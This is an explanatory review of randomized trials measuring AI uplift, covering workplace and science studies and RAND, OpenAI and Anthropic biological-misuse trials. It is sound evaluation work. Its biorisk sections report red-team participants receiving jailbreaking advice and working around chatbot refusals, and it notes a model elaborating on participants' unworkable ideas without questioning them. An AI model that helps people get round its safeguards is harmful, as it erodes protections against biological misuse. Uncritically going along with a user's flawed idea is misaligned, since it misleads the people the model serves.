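Between May and July 2024, a team that included some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports results for 791 employees from research and development (R&D) and commercial departments, who spent a day devising solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one R&D and one commercial employee, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

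Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. AI clearly helped people working alone, but its added benefit for pairs, about 0.15 standard deviations, was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24). Participants with AI also had an hour of training in how to use it, so the estimates combine the effects of the tool and the training. Their proposals were also much longer, which may have impressed the graders.

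In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied how the benefit of AI changes as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, recruited mainly through an online research platform, completed short tasks from their professions either without AI or with one of 13 models. They earned $15 for each acceptable submission and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

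Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and average base pay per minute by 81%. Base pay was a flat fee, so the 81% increase measures speed. If everyone had gained equally, task times would have fallen by about 45%. But Merali reports average task times of about 26 minutes across all participants and about 25 minutes among those without AI. A few very fast submissions can raise average pay per minute a lot while barely changing the average time, so 81% probably overstates the typical participant's gain.

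Merali estimated that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8%. The gains were concentrated in analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the effects on speed and quality were not distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited tool access, so this finding is weak evidence about agents that can carry out such steps themselves.

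The most surprising result is that, on the analysis and writing tasks, people with the best models submitted worse work than those models produced alone. Merali also graded the models' own answers to these tasks, which is the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift trial to include. Those grades rose from about 3.5 for the weakest model to 6 for the best, while people working with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever one they had. People therefore improved on the weakest models' answers. Those with the best models also lost money, because the models' own answers would usually have earned the bonus.

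Merali suggests that people stop working on an answer once it seems good enough. Whatever the reason, a trial that compared only people with and without AI would have missed the improvement in the models, because it would have found roughly the same gain in quality from an old model as from a new one.

The BCG and Procter & Gamble trials used GPT-4, and no one in Merali's trial had a full agent. Newer experiments have begun to fill these gaps, though some have no comparison group working without AI. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial that Harvard Business School researchers registered for February 2026, compares agents that employees build themselves, a centrally developed agent and an ordinary AI assistant. It can show which kind of AI works best in the company, but not how much any of them improves on working without AI. The consultancy Analysis Group has started a randomized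 experiment on whether structured guidance helps staff use AI well when reviewing scientific literature.

### Trials with researchers

There is little randomized evidence on how AI affects scientific research. The outcomes that matter most, such as whether a finding is new, true and useful, can take years to emerge, so researchers have tested parts of scientific work that they can score within a day or a month. These trials can show whether AI helps with checking a paper or prompts authors to revise one, but not whether it leads to more or better discoveries.

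The most informative trial is the AI Replication Games, a series of seven one-day events in 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly sorted 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to run the code and obtain the published numbers, look for errors, and propose and carry out two further tests of whether the paper's conclusions held up.

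Each team was randomly assigned to one of three ways of working. Human-only teams used no AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, running mainly on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Members of AI-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

| Result per team | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
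| Obtained the published numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, on average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, on average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI could hardly have raised the first of these results, because nearly every human-only team succeeded. The organizers had chosen findings they could reproduce themselves with small adjustments to the code. Finding errors left more room for improvement, but teams assisted by ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant.

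Brodeur and colleagues held discussions with 25 participants afterwards. Members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the trial detected no difference in how quickly human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results. METR's programmers also remembered saving time, but the measurements did not show it.

The results from the AI-led teams are the most dated part of the trial. They show what a chatbot could do in 2024 with a person passing files back and forth, which is a poor guide to what agents that run code on their own can do. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they were unpaid and became co-authors however well they did.

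*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer agents, meant to study how people and agents work together rather than to check the final answers. Five researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in social science and machine learning, some by hand and some with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They randomized who attempted which paper. The five also selected the papers and co-wrote the study, so their experience may not reflect how other researchers would fare.

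Scientists also write a lot of software, and AI may help them produce more of it while understanding it less. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment by Martin-Lopez and co-authors with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. Each participant worked both with and without AI, in a crossover design. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. For a scientist who has to defend an analysis, that loss of understanding could matter more than the time saved.

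The largest trial tested AI-written criticism of scientific papers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took 31,020 papers that scientists had posted online in the first half of 2024, before formal review. For about half the papers, they emailed the scientists a link to comments that a language model had written on their work. They sent the other scientists nothing, and counted how many revised versions appeared within a month.

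The emails raised the number of revisions by 12.6%, but the absolute increase was small because authors rarely revise a paper in any given month. Revisions rose from about 4 per 100 papers to about 4.5, or roughly 80 extra revisions across more than 15,000 papers. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so the effect on authors who read the comments was presumably larger.

A revision is also only weak evidence that a paper improved. Any email might also have prompted revisions by reminding authors of an unfinished draft, and the trial had no arm that received an email without comments. Wang and colleagues decided against one because authors might have dismissed it as spam. Authors who received comments seemed to make more substantive changes, but Wang and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. The effect was about 20% among papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking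 countries and close to zero among the rest. If that pattern holds, AI feedback may be most useful to scientists who have trouble getting comments from colleagues.

None of these trials took place in a laboratory. Randomized laboratory trials have mainly been part of research on misuse, as in the Los Alamos trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues and the later *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Both tested novices, who need different help from trained biologists, so the results don't carry over to working scientists.

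### The withdrawn materials-science paper

For about six months, one paper seemed to supply the missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool for proposing new compounds. The company had supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and randomly decided which teams received it first. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

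A doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the paper and presented it as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on R&D in a real workplace. It spread quickly, and according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, both the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn from public discussion (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It had conducted a confidential review and said student privacy laws prevented it from disclosing the outcome. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper thanked, had raised concerns with the university. They said nobody should rely on the findings, and that they were speaking out because the paper was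 already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

The paper was supposed to be a randomized study of trained scientists doing their normal jobs for long enough to produce patents and prototypes. No other study discussed here has all of these features. Brodeur and colleagues observed researchers for a day, and Wang and colleagues counted revisions for a month. The Procter & Gamble employees included R&D staff, but they wrote proposals rather than developing products.

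The paper also supplied the most striking evidence that AI helps experts most. It reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third, because the best scientists could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported the reverse for consultants. AI may still help expert scientists most, but this paper no longer supports that claim. MIT's decision is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists either. The question is as open as it was before the paper appeared, and any forecast that used the 44% figure needs another basis.

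### Demonstrations without a control arm

Much of the evidence cited to show that AI speeds up science comes from studies with no comparison group. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI system and then estimated how much time it had saved. All of them thought it had made them at least twice as fast, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times as fast. No group wrote the same assessment without AI, so these estimates can't be compared with a measured speedup.

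Computer science conferences have collected similar opinions about AI feedback on submitted papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in trials of a Google tool at two conferences in 2026, 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful. Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% said it had exposed gaps that took more than an hour to fix, which is good evidence that the tool finds real problems. The trials had no control arm, so they can't show how many of those problems a colleague or an ordinary reviewer would have caught.

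*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compared an AI system with a human team, each trying to reproduce the same 1996 paper. The humans spent about 45 hours and were slightly more accurate on some figures, while the AI system better recovered the paper's main theoretical finding. The result shows that such a system can match people on a demanding task, but a comparison on one paper isn't a trial and can't show how often this would happen.

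The best-known example in biology is *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025), in which OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, asked GPT-5 to improve a common, harmless laboratory procedure. The model proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and gave it the results for another round. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the standard procedure.

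The improvement is credible because the winning combination held up in three further experiments. Many promising variants did less well when the scientists retested them, which is common when researchers pick the best of many single measurements. Most of the gain came from a simple change to one step. OpenAI acknowledges that the result is specific to its setup and doesn't expect the more novel part of the method to replace the standard one for most uses.

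The 79-fold figure compares two versions of a procedure, so it isn't an estimate of uplift. The scientists followed the model's instructions, and nobody tried to improve the procedure without it. OpenAI chose this design to be sure that the ideas came from the model. If biologists without the model had achieved a fortyfold improvement with the same deadline and number of experiments, the model would have roughly doubled what they could do on their own.

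## What did RAND and OpenAI find when people planned biological attacks with AI?

In two studies published in January 2024, RAND and OpenAI tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant effect. RAND's teams wrote slightly worse plans with a chatbot than without one, while OpenAI's participants gave slightly better answers with one. Critics soon disputed OpenAI's interpretation because part of the gain would have been significant under a different statistical test.

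Both studies compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, criticized a 2023 exercise with undergraduates for having no such comparison.

### RAND's teams of attackers

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play the part of attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to working with language models.

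RAND wrote four scenarios, each with its own attackers, aims and resources. In one, the attackers were a doomsday cult. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different chatbot, which RAND calls LLM A and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It has not named the chatbots, which were available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to produce a written plan. The teams received advice on writing prompts and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse. Nobody did any laboratory work.

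Four experts in biology and four in security then rated each plan's feasibility on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss them. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, followed by the expert who had given the highest. Everyone scored the plan again after the discussion.

RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a single "viability" score using the geometric mean, which penalizes lopsided plans. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5.

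| Average score, out of 9 | Internet only (4 teams) | Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | Internet and LLM B (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Across both chatbots, plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower for viability than those written without it. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 64% of the time, so the result is no evidence that they made the plans worse. It is also only weak evidence that they didn't help, because RAND's published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. No team, with or without AI, came close to a plan that the experts would have called satisfactory.

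The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios to test the effect of prior knowledge. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third was good at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations, and it received the highest score of all. Three of the teams on that scenario used the same chatbot, LLM B, and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24.

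The top team's success is weak evidence about the effect of AI. According to Mouton and colleagues, its members did well on the biology because they read the scientific literature carefully, and they hardly needed their jailbreaking skills. Their score is also probably too high. The team finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they did not meet to discuss it. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar reduction would probably have put this team second.

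With so few teams, one team can change the result. One internet-only team used the first page of its plan to argue against the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest of the internet-only teams. Excluding that scenario would widen the internet-only teams' lead from 0.22 points to almost 0.6.

### Refusals and what RAND could conclude

The chatbots often refused to help. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and most of its teams told RAND that they had gone back to searching the internet. LLM B refused less often, but its teams had to work around its safeguards, got their answers in small pieces, and spent time checking them. One LLM B team said it had gotten the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the 12 main teams. METR's programmers similarly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

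RAND therefore estimated the effect of giving a team a public chatbot with its safeguards switched on. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 were not capable of helping to plan a biological attack, and compared such planning to the tasks beyond the "jagged technological frontier" in the consulting trial. The chat logs partly support this conclusion. The researchers found no output that gave a team a meaningful advantage, and the most worrying answers mostly repeated public information. But RAND did not test versions without safeguards, and a model that could have helped but refused would produce the same logs as a model that was unable to help.

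Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that their volunteers may have represented real attackers poorly, and that the design may have prevented anyone from writing a workable plan. In either case, the teams would have done badly even with very capable chatbots. They estimate that the exercise could have detected a change in viability of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams.

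RAND was less careful in announcing the result than in its report. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. On the report's last page, RAND wrote that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### OpenAI's 100 participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people, each working alone. Fifty had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet.

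The experts used a helpful-only research version of GPT-4. OpenAI would not give that version to the students, who used the standard GPT-4 with its safeguards.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. Each task involved a different agent and process, so nobody could put the answers together into anything usable. Participants did the tasks in random order in a supervised session of up to five hours, though most took about three hours.

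OpenAI measured five outcomes. An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the practical details those steps require) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and neither knew who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and asked them to rate how hard each task was.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI saw no effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty, and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

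The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing habits, because language models produce long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not bother to write it down. The same doubt applies to the longer proposals in the Procter & Gamble trial. It is less of a concern for accuracy, because graders looked for specific steps and gave no credit for later steps that depended on a missed earlier one.

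The trial can't show that AI helps experts more than students, partly because the students had a model that refused some requests. OpenAI counted a refusal or technical error in about 10% of the students' conversations, compared with 1% of the experts', and noticed that students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

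Some people in the AI arms never opened GPT-4, and the model had no browsing or other tools. The trial may therefore have understated how much GPT-4 could help a determined user.

### The dispute over significance

OpenAI ran 50 tests, one for each measure on each task in each group. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three false positives on average. To guard against this, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a difference counted as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time.

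With 25 people in each group, only a very large effect could pass such a test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple tests.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused his criticism on this footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who make many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and then report whichever one stands out. OpenAI, he said, had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with a language model would be more accurate, and needed only one test of overall accuracy to check it. He thought OpenAI had needlessly hidden a real effect, probably by accident.

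Marcus is largely right about the correction. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when results are correlated, as they are when the same people answer all five tasks. OpenAI could have tested total accuracy first and corrected only the tests of individual tasks. His case is weaker because OpenAI presented five outcome measures without naming a main one. Accuracy is the natural choice, but it is easier to defend when researchers commit to it before seeing the data. Marcus wanted OpenAI to repeat the trial with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

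His other statistical arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison assumes the five results are independent, but the same 25 experts did every task. If chance had put more of the abler experts in the AI arm, that arm would tend to come out ahead on all five.

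Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold for concern, a score of 8 or more, compared with one of the 25 without it. He described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He had also picked this task out of several, which makes a correction for multiple comparisons useful.

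He also dismissed the risk from people without expertise too quickly. He pointed out that few of the students reached a high score even with AI, but the students had never used the unrestricted model.

OpenAI and Marcus disagree less about the purpose of the test than their dispute suggests. OpenAI meant its trial to be a "tripwire", an early sign that a model had become dangerous, and wrote that for this purpose missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues later based their proposals for misuse trials on the same argument. OpenAI nevertheless used a method designed to avoid false alarms, and its headline finding resulted from that choice.

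Even a significant result would not have shown that the gain was dangerous. OpenAI said it did not know how large an improvement in access to information would have to be to matter, and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. It was surprised by how much participants could find online without AI, and took this as a sign that attackers are limited more by laboratory skills and access to equipment than by a lack of information. Marcus replied that real attackers could work in groups and take much longer than five hours, so a modest gain in the trial might become a larger one outside it.

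The unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped biologists write somewhat more accurate answers. How much it helped is uncertain, and the trial can't show whether that help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. The headline of a news item by Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, goes beyond the evidence, since nobody in the trial created anything.

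### Do the two studies disagree?

OpenAI suggested several reasons why it saw some improvement and RAND saw none. OpenAI's study had more participants, who worked alone on short questions, and its experts used a model that did not refuse. RAND's teams had to combine biology, logistics and a strategic aim in one plan over several weeks. A chatbot may well be more useful for a question that takes half an hour than for such a plan.

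The results may not conflict, since RAND's data are compatible with a moderate benefit and OpenAI's with a small one. RAND scored viability and OpenAI scored accuracy, so nobody can say how many points on one scale would equal a point on the other.

The RAND and OpenAI trials describe the situation at the start of 2024. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still reported that no study with an internet-only baseline had found a significant increase in risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites both trials but also cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The chatbots in the RAND and OpenAI trials are now three years old, so the results don't describe current models.

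### What OpenAI has tested since

OpenAI ran another human trial for its next major model, GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the standard model or a research version that did not refuse requests. Giving the research version its own arm was an improvement, because it let OpenAI separate the effect of safeguards from that of expertise. But the card shows the pass rates only in a chart, which makes the result hard to check or combine with others. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low.

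Government researchers also tested OpenAI's models in the laboratory. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos began assessing in July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with standard biological tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues later published the pilot, in which five novices used OpenAI's o1 model and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI completed a harmless laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but ten people are far too few to establish an effect.

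By July 2025, OpenAI was making its main decision about biological risk without such a trial. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the new model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

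None of the biological evaluations listed in that card compared people with and without the model. One used questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, covering the same five stages as the 2024 trial. The model answered them by itself, and another model graded the answers.

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version and rated how much it would help different kinds of users. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, but they also found errors that could set a partly experienced person back by months. The experts probably noticed things that a score would miss, but their judgments are informed opinions rather than measurements. Such opinions can be wrong, as they were when experts forecast the result of METR's first trial and got even its direction wrong.

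OpenAI has good reasons not to run a large trial for every model. Such trials are expensive, and OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that each one exposes more people to information about biological threats. New models also arrive faster than a careful trial can finish. Once a company has decided to apply its strictest safeguards for a given risk, a trial may not change what it does.

In 2026, OpenAI continued to classify new models as High in biology and chemistry, including the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed at High in September instead of moving up to "Critical". The public evidence on these newer models comes mostly from tests of the model alone and from expert judgment. In April, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's fixed sets of questions.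 SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", meaning tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but this was the testers' own assessment, not a comparison with experts working unaided.

Other developers still run planning trials with people. Anthropic has used control groups that had only the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a five-hour trial with 20 participants whose only comparison was between two models.

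### What RAND has done since

RAND recruited 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 for its later human trial, the cyberattack study mentioned earlier. That was more than three times as many people as in the biological exercise. In biology, RAND has turned to testing AI systems directly, as Lee, Worland and colleagues did in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*

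Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reach a very different conclusion from that of 2024 in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that supposedly can be learned only in the laboratory. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

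A single success can show that the barrier can be overcome, but not how many others it has stopped. Mouton and colleagues cited a database in which only 36 of more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. That record mostly predates useful chatbots, so it can't show how much difference they make now. RAND's 2024 trial can't show this either, because its teams used 2023 models that often refused to answer.

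## What have Anthropic's biological uplift trials found?

In Anthropic's trials, people with access to its model Claude wrote better plans and laboratory protocols than people with only the internet, but their protocols still had serious flaws. In April 2026, the best protocol by a biologist using Anthropic's most capable model contained two errors, either of which would have made the procedure fail. Since then, Anthropic has relied mainly on expert opinion and on exercises in which every team has the model, which makes it harder to tell how much its newest models add.

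### The planning trials of 2025

To test its Claude 4 models, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a helpful-only Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, each group had 8 to 10 members, who were hired through the firms SepalAI and Mercor and had up to two days to write their plans. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

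Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with a Claude 4 model scored much higher than the control group, especially those with Claude Opus 4. Their plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make a plan fail. Anthropic cautions that a written plan imperfectly represents a real attempt, which also requires materials, practical skill and persistence.

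Anthropic contrasted this result with a 2023 experiment of similar design, evidently RAND's, that found no significant difference. It pointed out that models had become much better since then, which is probably part of the explanation, but the trials differed in other ways. RAND's teams had to work around chatbots that often refused to answer, while Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards. RAND also scored whether a whole operation was viable, while Anthropic scored only people's plans for acquiring a weapon.

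Anthropic used the trial in deciding how to release Opus 4. Its policy at the time ranked protections by AI Safety Level (ASL) and required ASL-3 protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists the planning trial alongside expert red-teaming and several automated tests. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out this level of help from Opus 4, and released the model with ASL-3 protections, including automated filters, called classifiers, that block a narrow range of dangerous biological content.

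Anthropic described the decision as precautionary. Its tests no longer showed that Opus 4 was safe, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic therefore treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, which OpenAI did not do in its 2024 trial of GPT-4.

Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biological procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well, so there was little room for AI to help. Anthropic thought this might mean that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people suppose. The pilot was too small and its procedures too easy to settle that question, and Anthropic went on to co-sponsor a larger laboratory study.

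### Counting the errors that would ruin a protocol

In its next series of trials, Anthropic gave biologists a narrower task that graders could score more precisely. The participants had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefense. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. The graders used a 96-point rubric and checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

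Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares three groups of people with five attempts by the model alone. It also includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic shows the control group's average only in a chart. An anonymous wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists it as 11.6, but this is unconfirmed, and the page's number for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's.

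| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the internet only | 6 | 11.6 (unconfirmed) |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control arm, which had only six people. The Mythos Preview group had about 63% fewer critical failures, if the wiki's figure is right. Anthropic did not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random, so differences in skill may have contributed to the gap.

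The ranking of the models is less certain. People with Mythos Preview did better on average than people with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not call that difference significant. People with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic noted that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. Chance could also shift the average of a group of ten by about one failure.

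Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker, so the trial measured the combined effect of several years of progress in AI. That baseline is sensible for tracking how much AI has changed the overall danger, but a company deciding whether to release a model would also want to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. The closest figure for that is the gap of 2.3 critical failures between the groups with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

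### What would have counted as a warning

Anthropic set its threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, or 24%. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two.

A simple calculation suggests why an average of 1.8 critical failures would be worrying. Suppose all 18 checks are equally hard and failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another. With an average of 1.8, people pass each check 90% of the time, and about 15% of protocols pass all 18. With an average of 4.3, fewer than 1% do. But skilled participants tend to avoid many errors at once, so flawless protocols would be more common than this at either average.

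The average also counts all errors equally, although some would be much easier to correct than others. Cutting the number of errors from about 12 to four could help a team with an experienced virologist a great deal, because the virologist might spot and fix the four that remain. It might barely help a beginner, who could follow the same protocol and fail without knowing why. Anthropic also stressed that a perfect protocol would still leave a lot to do, because the laboratory procedure is difficult even for experts.

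All five of the model's solo attempts scored at least as well as the median person working with Mythos Preview, with three to five critical failures each. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could write alone, much as Merali found with consultants and analysts. The comparison is imperfect because the model had more tools when it worked alone and made only five attempts. If the pattern holds, a person without a biology degree could obtain a protocol of similar quality but would still lack the training needed to judge it or carry it out.

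### A trial without a comparison group

Anthropic also tested the same model, Mythos Preview, in what it called a "catastrophic biology scenario uplift trial". Ten PhD-level biologists, again without weapons expertise, had up to 16 hours with the model to write a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic did not describe a control group without the model. Outside experts instead judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan could work.

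Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and if the result had stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. Even the best plan had technical gaps that experts could identify, and the graders considered the results similar to those for earlier models. The graders also noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

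The exercise is a useful way to look for dangerous plans, since even one would have been alarming. But it cannot measure uplift, because graders see only the finished plan and have to guess which parts the author could have produced unaided.

### What replaced the protocol trial

In June 2026, Anthropic released its next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use and Mythos is for approved users. The protocol trial is no longer among the tests in the June system card. The table shows how the biological tests with people changed.

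| Model and date | Main tests with groups of people | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Planning trial | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Protocol trial and scenario trial | In the protocol trial only |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Scenario trial and crop-disease exercise | None described |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Crop-disease exercise | None described |

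Anthropic repeated the scenario trial in June with five teams of three instead of ten individuals. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models, much like the teams RAND had suggested in 2023. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Only a chemistry trial had a control group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift in that trial but did not give average scores for the two groups in its card.

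In the new crop-disease exercise, six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant-disease specialists, including two of the world's leading experts in the relevant area, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

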